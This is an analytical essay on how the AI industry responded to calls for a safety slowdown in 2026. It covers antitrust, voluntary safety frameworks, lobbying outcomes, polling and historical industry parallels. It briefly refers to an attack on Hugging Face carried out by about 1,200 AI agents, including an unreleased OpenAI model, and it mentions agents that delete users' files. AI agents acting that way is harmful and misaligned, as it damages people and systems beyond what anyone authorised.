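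Some of Anthropic's other positions bring it clearer commercial benefits. It did not sign a July 2026 industry letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It says it has never advocated banning them, but according to Willison it does want a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", the training of models on the outputs of a competitor's model. This would reduce the spread of dangerous abilities and also protect Anthropic's product from cheap imitations. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block dangerous models, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that this would revive accusations that the company wanted to lock in its dominance. Whether the policy would have that effect depends on how fast the reviews were and which developers they covered.

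thezvi makes a good argument against the idea that the warnings are marketing. The companies discourage their own staff from talking about extinction, he writes, and the most worried employees feel they have to resign before they can speak. A company may simply want to control its message, so this doesn't exclude a commercial motive. But fear is an odd way to sell a product when, according to a poll that thezvi quotes, nearly eight in ten Americans want to slow or stop its development. Townhall itself passes on a CNBC report that Anthropic's filing for its planned share offering would list the backlash against AI as a risk to the business.

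A company can also profit from a rule that the public needs. Philip Morris supported the 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco, while its competitors called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on advertising and new products would help the leading brand. DuPont was developing substitutes to sell when it came to support an international phase-out of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, but it was still right about the danger.

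ExxonMobil's support for a carbon tax is a less flattering precedent. In 2021 activists secretly filmed one of the company's lobbyists saying that such a tax would never happen and that backing it gave the company a talking point. Its chief executive said the remarks did not represent the company's position. A company risks little by endorsing a policy that is unlikely to be adopted, such as a worldwide agreement to slow AI, so it makes more sense to judge a developer by what it does about bills that might pass.

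### Would a joint slowdown be a cartel?

On 13 September 2026 Sacks told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down, saying their companies were the frontier. He added, "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel." In the same post, printed in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he said that slowing down was good business after the Hugging Face attack.

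Sacks is right that either company could slow down by itself without asking anyone, but it would lose ground to the other. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would do better by cooperating but each does better by defecting. OpenAI did act alone to some extent when it paused some of its training after the attack. But Sacks also told the two companies that the easiest course was to "agree not to build" superintelligence, and such an agreement between competitors is what raises the antitrust question.

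Price-fixing companies face a prisoner's dilemma too, so a cartel and a safety pact can look alike from outside. But price-fixing hurts the companies' customers, whereas an agreement not to release something dangerous benefits the people it might have harmed. The companies may also save money by agreeing, possibly a lot, since the leading laboratories spend billions of dollars on training.

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* concludes that a joint slowdown raises significant problems under the act, and that existing protections for joint research cover only part of what companies would need. A safety motive may not be much of a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that a professional society of engineers could not justify an agreement to avoid price competition by arguing that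 competitive bidding would make buildings unsafe.

Antitrust specialists disagree about how antitrust law applies to AI, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. John Bergmayer of the consumer group Public Knowledge thinks the laboratories have put themselves in a difficult position by talking about slowing down, when they could have agreed on safety protocols and let the delays follow. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks an agreement that prevents a catastrophe is lawful because it increases output in the long run. Roger Alford of Notre Dame warns that an agreement not to adopt some safety measure could count as collusion over quality. The European Union fined carmakers roughly $1 billion for agreeing not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. By that precedent, AI companies should avoid any common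 standard that stops one of them from being safer than the rest.

Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company within days. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they built their complaint from the companies' public statements, so the case will test the law more than it will reveal secrets. *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the plaintiffs accept that safety may require a slowdown, and that their lawyer says AI could "kill us all" if private agreements control it. Altman has said that OpenAI doesn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work on safety.

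Companies nevertheless asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, which the Trump administration called "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse". The cartel charge is strong against a broad exemption, because companies could use it to discuss prices, customers and hiring. It is much weaker against a narrow one that lets companies agree on safety tests and training limits, in meetings that officials attend, with public minutes.

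### Voluntary commitments

AI developers have made many voluntary concessions to their critics. The most developed are safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed. A framework lists dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and sets out tests for them. If a model crosses a threshold, the company promises to add safeguards before going further.

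AI companies can rewrite their own safety frameworks. In 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without similar safeguards. Time reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its original promise not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate protections. Seven months later Amodei was calling for an industry-wide slowdown. He could argue that the change supports his case, since competition had weakened even the most safety-minded company's promise. A critic could as easily conclude that Anthropic keeps its promises only until they hurt its business.

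Giving outside evaluators access is a bigger concession because they may find things the company would rather hide. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that the company had given six METR staff members access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

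Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. But bank examiners work for the government and the bank cannot make them leave, whereas METR is there by invitation. Sacks also doubts METR's independence. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, reports that some of METR's money came from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The article acknowledges that METR says it takes no money from AI companies.

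Donors who worry about AI would presumably want METR to find problems, so those ties don't suggest that it will go easy on developers in general. It might go easier on Anthropic than on OpenAI, which readers can check by comparing its reports on the two. The American Conservative also says Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If that is right, it is a more ordinary and probably more serious conflict of interest, because Accenture could lose $200 million a year.

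On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology executives, including Amodei, Zuckerberg and Musk, signed a one-page accord. It commits companies to internal controls on their models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes a line saying it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time". Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* explains that no one can enforce it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

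The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, is weaker. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, while Google, Meta, the United States and China did not.

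In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that companies use protective work of this kind to avoid or reshape regulation. One of their examples is federated learning, in which a model learns from data on people's own devices. This protects privacy, but it also lets a company argue that it never collected the data and that privacy law does not apply. They also argue that companies' safety evaluations and alignment techniques steer regulators towards standards that the industry controls.

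Their analysis explains how this can happen but does not measure how often it does. OpenAI's letter on SB 53 is a clear example because it offered voluntary testing in place of a state's rules. But voluntary measures can also lead to law. SB 53 required companies to publish and follow the frameworks they had written for themselves. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as the start of legislation that would require risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of development. It therefore matters whether a company offers voluntary measures as a basis for legislation or as a reason not to legislate.

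### What Responsible Care achieved

The chemical industry spent years trying voluntary safety measures. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's American trade association responded in the late 1980s with Responsible Care, which required every member to adopt codes of practice on matters such as pollution and plant safety. At first the programme had no outside inspections and no explicit penalties for members that fell behind.

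King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared plants owned by members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with those of other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. They used the toxic releases that plants must report to the government, adjusted for each plant's size and type of business. Members improved more slowly than non-members, and the study found no evidence that joining made companies improve faster. King and Lenox suggest that a programme without penalties attracts companies that want its good name without the work, and that outside checks and the threat of expulsion would help. The industry later introduced outside certification.

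Companies chose when to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the study missed. But a later study by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, which tried to correct for this, found that members' plants polluted about 16% more than comparable plants. They also found that Responsible Care cut accidents at members' plants by roughly two-thirds. Accidents can destroy a company's own equipment and kill its own workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people, which may explain why a voluntary programme worked better against accidents.

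For AI, this supports Zuckerberg and Sacks up to a point. Customers will not buy an agent that deletes their files, so companies will probably fix such faults without a law. But most of the cost of a catastrophe would fall on people who are not customers. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, it would pay only a tenth of the cost even if the courts took everything it had. Its decisions about risk would therefore reflect only that tenth.

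### Five points of comparison

AI differs from the industries people usually compare it with in who holds the evidence, whether the harm has already happened, whether insiders are among the critics, whether rivals fund critics, and how much the state wants the technology.

| Industry | Who held the evidence | Harm when critics spoke up | Critics inside the industry | Rivals who funded critics | State support |
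|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | Companies and outside doctors | Already happening | Very few | A little, from makers of nicotine patches | Moderate, for taxes and farmers |
| Pesticides | Manufacturers and government scientists | Already happening | Few | None known | Strong, for farming |
| Nuclear power | Government and utilities | Mostly a forecast | Some engineers | Little | Very strong |
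| Fossil fuels | Oil companies and public scientists | A forecast that came true | Few | Gas companies, against coal | Strong, for energy |
| Genetically modified crops | Seed companies | A forecast | Few | Organic food companies | Strong in the US, weaker in Europe |
| AI | Mostly the developers | Some present harm; catastrophe is a forecast | Many, including chief executives | Anthropic | Very strong |

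Outsiders depend on AI developers for evidence more than they did on cigarette makers. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill linked smoking to lung cancer by interviewing patients in London hospitals, and they needed nothing from the companies. Outsiders can test an AI model once it is on sale, but the models that attacked Hugging Face included one that OpenAI had not released. Because the company let investigators in, the public knows that about 1,200 agents were involved and exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

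Seed companies are closer to AI developers in this respect. In 2009, 26 insect scientists complained to the US Environmental Protection Agency that the companies' licences prevented independent research on modified maize. But a study of an AI model may be out of date in five months, whereas one of a maize variety is still useful after five years.

The tobacco comparison also fails because AI developers don't know whether AI will cause human extinction. Cigarette makers privately accepted that smoking caused cancer while they denied it in public. No leaked document has shown AI developers hiding a known answer about extinction, and several of their leaders publicly express much the same concerns as their worried employees. Critics who expect secret files to settle the question will probably be disappointed.

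An even more important difference is that the harm from tobacco and pesticides had occurred when people denied it. Someone who doubted in 1965 that cigarettes caused cancer was rejecting studies of people who had already died, and Rachel Carson could point to dead birds in sprayed towns. People who doubt that AI will cause extinction are rejecting a forecast, so it is unfair to equate them with tobacco's paid doubters.

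Forecasts of AI catastrophe have a weaker basis than forecasts of global warming or reactor accidents. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes found in 2023 that Exxon's own scientists had predicted global warming accurately from the late 1970s, because they could work from the physics of carbon dioxide. In 1975 a US government study used the failure rates of pumps, valves and people to estimate the chance of a reactor core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, and critics could dispute each step. Four years later a core partly melted at Three Mile Island, when American reactors had been running for only a few hundred reactor-years. AI has neither a settled theory nor failure rates to work from, so experts' estimates of P(doom) vary widely, which is a reason to distrust confident estimates, whether very high or very low.

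Criticism from insiders is much more common in AI. Jeffrey Wigand was nearly alone among senior tobacco scientists in speaking out. The nuclear industry came closer in 1976, when three engineers resigned from General Electric and told Congress that its reactors were unsafe. Jacob Coxon did something similar in AI fifty years later, and Amodei agreed with him, whereas General Electric's chief executive did not agree with the engineers. The closest precedent for the pacing letter comes from academic biology rather than an industry. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to some experiments that combined the genes of different organisms, and the next year a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the halt with graded safety precautions. Most of these biologists worked at universities, and the government agency that funded much of their research could withhold grants from anyone who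 ignored its rules. Few frontier developers depend on such grants.

Many AI insiders who criticize the industry still build its product, so they also have to explain why, which Wigand never had to do. They usually say that others would build it anyway, with less care. Each of them could be right about this, and the result could still be a race that none of them wants.

Companies have funded critics of their rivals before. Between 2007 and 2010, the natural gas industry, mainly Chesapeake Energy, gave more than $25 million to the Sierra Club, an environmental group that was campaigning against coal. Gas competes with coal, so Chesapeake stood to gain when coal plants closed. Anthropic's gift to Public First Action differs because the rules the group wants would also bind Anthropic. The gas industry money did not make the Sierra Club's arguments about coal any weaker, but the club was embarrassed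 when the public learned of it in 2012, after the club had stopped taking it.

Nuclear power is the best comparison for the state's role. The US government invented the technology for war, then wanted a civilian industry to show that it had other uses. Until 1975 a single agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted and regulated reactors, and critics complained that promoting them corrupted its regulation. Trump has similarly described AI as a contest, saying "Whoever wins super intelligence wins." His administration has also punished a developer for setting limits, whereas the government never pressured cigarette makers to make their product more dangerous. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance at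 home or fully autonomous weapons.

But the United States has controlled nuclear power more tightly than AI. Private companies could not own a reactor there until Congress allowed it in 1954, and they then needed a federal licence to build one and another to run it. AI companies developed their technology before any such controls existed, and in the United States they can still train a more capable model without a licence.

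## Do these tactics work?

The United States has no licensing rule for AI, which suits most of the investors and trade groups that campaigned against regulation, but their campaigns may not be the reason. Congress has also failed for more than a decade to pass a general privacy law, and it may simply be slow to regulate technology. The tactics' effects on laws, public opinion and the critics' capacity to act are best judged separately. The evidence so far suggests that the industry's allies have been fairly good at weakening laws and poor at persuading the public.

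Lobbying is hard to evaluate because companies fight hardest against the bills most likely to pass. Suppose a bill that worries companies has a 60% chance of passing and lobbying cuts this to 40%, while the bills they ignore pass 10% of the time. The bills they lobbied against would pass four times as often as the others, even though the lobbying worked. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the lobbying, and they have no record of the bills that legislators were too nervous to introduce.

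### Laws

| Measure | What the main trade groups wanted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California's first safety bill | Its defeat | Governor vetoed it, September 2024 |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws, in a federal budget bill | Its passage | Senate removed it by 99 to 1, July 2025 |
| SB 53, California's second safety bill | Its defeat | Governor signed a weakened version, September 2025 |
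| Federal preemption in the annual defence bill | Its passage | Republican leaders dropped it, December 2025 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Its defeat, or a closer match to SB 53 | Governor signed it in December 2025 and a narrower version in March 2026 |
| Pause on large data centres, Maine | Its defeat | Governor vetoed it, April 2026 |
| Colorado's 2024 AI Act | Narrower duties | State replaced it with a milder law, May 2026 |
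| Pause on large data centres, New York | No pause | Governor imposed one for up to a year, July 2026 |
| SB 315, Illinois | No compulsory audits | Governor signed it with annual audits, July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, US Congress | A national law that overrides state ones | Still pending, December 2026 |

The industry's clearest failure has been its attempt to win federal preemption. NetChoice, a trade group, asked for "one national standard", according to Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026), but Congress has not passed one. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a centre-right think tank, told Roll Call that the main objection to the ten-year ban was that "you can't preempt something with nothing". Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) reports that several lawmakers and governors from the president's own Republican Party fiercely opposed putting the ban in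 the defence bill.

Offering critics something in return did not help much either. In June 2026 a bipartisan pair of House members proposed a three-year block on state laws about how companies build AI models, along with twice-yearly audits of the largest developers. Unions, consumer advocates and a House Democratic commission rejected the proposal within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Its sponsors split it into eleven bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

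The industry did better at softening state laws. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 became weaker after lobbying by technology companies. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after legislators agreed to lower its penalties and limit it to developers with more than $500 million in revenue (Mondaq, *New York's RAISE Act*). The narrower version takes effect in January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

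Two lawsuits against Colorado's AI Act may have succeeded without a ruling. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the law, and Broadband Breakfast reports that Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement before any court had decided. The privacy group EPIC complained that the replacement removed many safety and testing requirements. But Polis had doubted the original law since he signed it in 2024, and the state had already postponed it once, so the lawsuits probably helped people who already wanted to change it.

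Critics did better in Illinois, where the law requires annual outside audits, which California's legislators had dropped from SB 53. The Illinois House passed the Illinois bill unanimously and only five senators voted against it, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, while TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a safety group that helped shape the bill, told WTOP News that it still has a large gap. The auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, so a company with a poor framework can pass.

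Whether these state laws count as a victory for the critics depends on what they are compared with. In 2023 no American state regulated catastrophic risk from AI, and three now do. But the laws impose lighter duties and smaller penalties on developers than SB 1047 would have. The developers' support for the Illinois law could mean that the critics had persuaded them, that the bill required little they were not already doing, or, probably, both.

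The fight over data centres has gone differently, because a governor or council can refuse a permit. According to Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026), Governor Hochul's pause covers data centres that use 50 megawatts or more. In *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026), Data Center Watch counts fourteen legislatures with bills to restrict data centres, but most of the restrictions in force are local.

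New York's one-year pause on building big data centres gave up less than the headlines suggested, because the state has not been a destination for the largest ones, according to AP's *New York won’t build big data centers for a year* (2026). Maine's governor vetoed a similar pause because it would have blocked a project in a town that was struggling after its mill closed. The Data Center Coalition, a trade association, had argued that the Maine bill would also deter investment by other industries (AP's *Data Center Boom Meets Resistance in Maine* (2026)). The town's need for jobs seems to have mattered more to the governor than this general warning.

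More than 40 companies, including Airbus and the chip-machine maker ASML, asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause in the EU's AI Act. That November the European Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk uses, some of them until August 2028. Another reason for the proposal was that the technical standards firms would need to comply were late.

### Public opinion

Americans have become more hostile to AI while the industry has spent heavily to reassure them. In April 2025, 44% of people polled by Quinnipiac University expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. By March 2026, 55% did.

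Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults online over four days ending on 20 September 2026, just after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 11% thought AI was having a positive impact on society and 39% a negative one, the highest negative share since Reuters and Ipsos first asked in March. More respondents said slowing AI development would be good (55%) than bad (13%).

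An ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll in October found that 57% thought AI was bad for society and 42% thought it was good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The difference from the 39% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll a month earlier does not show that hostility grew that much, because half of the people in that poll were unsure or gave no answer, whereas almost everyone in the October poll chose a side. People in the October poll were also evenly divided on whether AI was good for them personally, and a third saw a high risk of human extinction.

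Poll results on the race with China also depend on how the question is worded. When Reuters and Ipsos made people choose, 73% said safe and responsible development was more important and 23% said staying ahead of other countries was. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults on 16 to 18 September, found that most people also think the United States must develop AI faster than China does. Very few wanted to stop AI development altogether. So the public supports the message about China, but not as a reason to neglect safety. The polls also don't show that the industry persuaded anyone of that message, since Americans were worried about China long before AI companies advertised on the subject.

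Views on data centres changed fastest. In September 2025, the news site Heatmap found that 44% of Americans would welcome one near them and 42% would oppose it. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that by August 2026, 65% opposed one in their community. In NBC's exit poll that November, 76% of voters were opposed. The polls asked different questions, and voters are not a sample of all adults, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large change. Opposition might have grown even faster without the industry's advertising, but polls can't show whether it would have.

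### How much AI mattered in the November 2026 elections

*Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that 23% of voters in the NBC exit poll called AI and data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a "major" factor. The subject still came last of the five issues on the list. Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026) gives figures of 90% for corruption and 89% for the cost of living. Voters rated each issue separately, so they could call all of them important.

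NBC also asked respondents to choose the most important issue facing the country from six options, which did not include AI. The economy got 39% and the state of democracy 33%, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026). CBS News (2026) found that about six in ten voters said Trump was a factor in their House vote.

In the August survey, opponents of data centres preferred the local Democrat for the House by 48% to 25%. A link remained after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. But it could run in either direction, since some people may have turned against data centres because Democratic candidates they already liked did. Many other opponents voted Republican anyway. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans were against having one in their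 area.

The result in Texas shows how hard it is to tell whether these tactics work. Governor Greg Abbott, who had called his state the future "epicenter of AI development", said it would stop issuing permits for data centres, but he lost to Gina Hinojosa, who wanted a full moratorium. Voters may not have believed his change of mind, or they may have been voting on something else in a bad year for Republicans.

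Local ballots are better evidence because they asked only about data centres. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that voters in ten states decided 41 local measures and sided with the industry in one, in Harwood, North Dakota. In the Ohio city of Oregon, opponents of limits on data centres spent more than $300,000 and lost. Such measures reach the ballot where residents are already angry, so the results overstate how strongly the whole country would vote against the industry. They still show that an advertising campaign can do little once residents have made up their minds.

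Some voters also punished a project's supporters. In June, Stuart Adams, president of Utah's Senate, lost his Republican primary by 43% to 34% after championing the huge data centre that Kevin O'Leary is investing in. O'Leary's accusations that local opponents were working for China did not prevent Adams's defeat.

### What experiments show about attacks and warnings

Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of a message, though in an artificial setting. In two experiments that Ralph Barnes and colleagues published in 2018, more than 600 students and other adults read scientific claims, some followed by criticism of the evidence, the scientist, or both. Attacks on the scientist lowered belief in a claim about as much as attacks on the evidence did. Alleging a conflict of interest lowered it about as much as alleging fraud.

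This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes readers will ask whether a critic's funding is relevant. Safety critics also gain from it when they point out who invested in Fei-Fei Li's company. But the participants in the experiment had never heard of the scientists and had no chance to read a reply. Geoffrey Hinton's reputation should give him more protection than those scientists had, while the two or three employees of an unknown nonprofit are in a position more like theirs.

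Several studies have tested what happens when a few dissenting experts get equal attention. In 2017 John Cook, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker gave 714 Americans material about climate change. An article that gave contrarians as much room as mainstream scientists made people underestimate how much the scientists agreed. The effect disappeared when a warning beforehand explained how tobacco companies had used supposed experts to make a settled question look open.

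The same year, Sander van der Linden and colleagues measured such effects by asking about 2,000 Americans to estimate what share of climate scientists accept that humans are causing global warming. Reading that the figure was 97% raised estimates by about 20 percentage points. A misleading petition, supposedly signed by thousands of dissenting scientists, lowered them by about 9. Seeing both left estimates almost unchanged. A brief warning about such petitions preserved a third of the 20-point gain, and a detailed warning preserved two-thirds.

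These results carry over to AI only in part. Climate scientists largely agree, so giving both sides equal time misleads the audience. AI researchers are divided about extinction, and an article that quotes both Hinton and Yann LeCun describes the field fairly. Anyone can also use advance warnings. A company that tells people to expect "fear-mongering" is using the same method, and it could make them resist a true warning.

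Accusations of foreign backing probably work mainly on people who already dislike the accused. In a study published in 2020, Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks tested how Americans react to foreign interference in elections. People were more likely to condemn it, and to lose faith in democracy, when the foreign power had helped the opposing party than when it had helped their own. The scenarios concerned candidates, not protest movements. If the pattern holds, Senator Cotton's charge that Beijing misled opponents of data centres should do poorly with those opponents, because they included 52% of his fellow Republicans in the August survey.

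Fewer experiments have tested messages about AI itself. The most useful are three that Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published in 2025, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation and other present harms. This is evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from them. Similar experiments on the industry's own messages, such as the race with China or the "doomer" label, would be useful, with a follow-up some weeks later.

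### Do extreme groups hurt moderate ones?

Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. It can make moderates look reasonable by comparison, or damage the whole movement's reputation. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this in 2022 with 2,772 people, who read about moderate and radical groups campaigning on animal rights or climate change. Support for the moderate group rose when the radical group used more extreme tactics, but not when it merely had more extreme aims.

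Markus Ostarek and colleagues found something similar outside the laboratory. They surveyed the same people in Britain before and after the group Just Stop Oil blocked London's orbital motorway in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose slightly, from about 50% to 53%, and it rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil.

Violence seems to be different. Riots broke out in Barcelona in 2016 during a national survey, so Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza could compare people who answered before and after. Support for Spain's anti-austerity 15-M movement fell by about 12 percentage points, mostly among people with weaker ties to the movement, while its core supporters hardly changed their minds.

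Stop AI's blockades resemble the British case and might help PauseAI. The attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026 is closer to the Barcelona case, or worse. Yet the Reuters/Ipsos figures show no lasting damage to the critics' cause, since hostility to AI was higher in September than in March. The Hugging Face break-in happened between those months and could easily have hidden a loss of sympathy. Attitudes towards the activists may also have changed without affecting attitudes towards AI.

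### Can a campaign divide the critics?

The effect on critics' capacity is the hardest to measure. OpenAI's subpoenas took up small nonprofits' time and prevented The Midas Project from getting insurance. Over the same period, the safety movement gained a well-funded election network and 1,300 signatures from inside the laboratories. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus. The movement has grown, but that doesn't help any employee who decided to keep quiet after OpenAI dismissed three colleagues. Researchers could compare the budgets and staff of nonprofits that received subpoenas with those of similar groups that did not.

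A company could also weaken its critics by getting them to quarrel. Park and Tegmark (2023) built a mathematical model of this in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* to study why illustrators and writers who were already losing work to AI got so little help from people whose jobs were safe for now. Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, so he has a stake in a united movement.

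In the model, the critics consist of m equal parts and the industry of n equal parts, and the industry's total strength is s times the critics'. They fight one battle after another. The critics triumph once they have won n more battles than they have lost, and they are beaten once they have lost m more than they have won. In the simplest version, their chance of winning any one battle is 1/(1 + x), where x = sm/n. Splitting up makes x larger, because each part is then weaker. The critics' chance of winning the whole conflict is

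q = (1 − x^m) / (1 − x^(m+n)),

or m/(m + n) when x is exactly 1.

Suppose the industry is twice as strong as the critics and has four parts. United critics win 52% of the time, but only 33% if they split into two camps and 6% if they split into four. Park and Tegmark prove that unity is always best against a strong enough opponent. But if the industry had only half the critics' strength, united critics would win 88% of the time and three camps 95%, because a divided movement can survive more defeats. The industry's unity matters too. If the developers in the first example also formed a single bloc, united critics would win 33% of the time instead of 52%. By that reasoning, Anthropic's split from OpenAI over regulation has helped the critics.

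The model then asks why critics would stay divided if unity is better. Joining a coalition has an immediate cost, c, and victory brings a benefit, b, every year afterwards. If people discount the future at a rate r, the benefit is worth b/(e^r − 1) today. Joining therefore pays only if

(rise in the chance of victory) × b/(e^r − 1) > c.

Suppose two camps could raise their chance of success from 33% to 52% by uniting, and success would be worth $1,000 a year to each member. Someone who discounts the future at 5% a year would value the rise at about $3,600 and would pay $1,000 to join. Someone who discounts it at 50% would value the rise at about $280 and would refuse. Park and Tegmark call this myopia. People will also refuse if they think the cause is hopeless, because they don't expect uniting to improve their chances. A message that AI is inevitable, or that its dangers are far away, could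 therefore weaken a movement without changing anyone's opinion about whether the dangers are real.

A campaign could divide critics by setting present harms against future ones, but there is little evidence that one has. Park and Tegmark cite a podcast on which Mark Zuckerberg said that existing misuse of AI would be a big challenge whether or not an existential crisis came later. They think this encourages listeners to see present and future harms as competing concerns, but he may only have been giving his opinion. Hoes and Gilardi also found that worry about one kind of harm does not reduce worry about the other.

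The model also relies on the assumption that all the critics want the same thing. Illustrators want payment for their work, residents want cheaper electricity, and PauseAI wants a halt to frontier development. A company could satisfy the residents without agreeing to anything PauseAI wants. When such a coalition breaks up, some of its members may have got what they wanted.

A fair test would be to show some data-centre opponents a message calling extinction risk hype, show others nothing, and then ask both groups to give money or time to a joint campaign. Company documents about targeting one faction would be stronger evidence of intent. The local ballots fit the model's less well-known result. In individual Ohio towns, the neighbours are probably stronger than the developers, and they won one town at a time without a united national movement.

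### How Europe rejected genetically modified crops

The history of genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe shows that a rich industry can lose. In the mid-1980s few Europeans had heard of the technology. By 1996 many opposed it, but the seed companies still expected to sell their crops in Europe as they did in the United States. Worldwide sales of GM seed grew from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999, but by then European governments had almost entirely closed their market to GM crops.

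Opposition then grew quickly after several events, most of which had nothing to do with GM crops. In March 1996 the British government admitted, after years of saying that beef was safe, that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with "mad cow disease". The first GM soya reached Europe the same year, and scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in February 1997. Newspapers became much more negative about GM food. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece, and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

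Campaigners then put pressure on the shops. Between March 1998 and the spring of 1999, Britain's main supermarkets promised to remove GM ingredients from their own products. They gave up little by doing so, since shoppers saw no benefit in GM food and could buy something else. The American company Monsanto spent about $5 million on European advertising in 1998. A leaked internal study found that British support for GM food was collapsing during the advertising campaign, and Monsanto's chief executive later admitted that the company had antagonised more people than it had persuaded.

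From 1997 several national governments also banned GM crops that the EU had approved, and by 1998 Green parties, which opposed the technology, had joined the governments of France and Germany. In June 1999 five countries announced that they would block new approvals. The EU approved no new GM products until 2004, and in 2001 it adopted stricter rules on assessing and labelling them. By 2018 European farmers were growing less than 100,000 hectares of GM crops, while American farmers grew more than 70 million.

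The same companies won the fight over GM foods in America and lost it in Europe, so their skill at public relations can't be the main explanation. Europe had a recent food scandal, cautious retailers and many governments that could each say no. Large reviews have since found that approved GM foods are no riskier to eat than conventional ones, so the campaigners' success in Europe doesn't show that they were right about the science.

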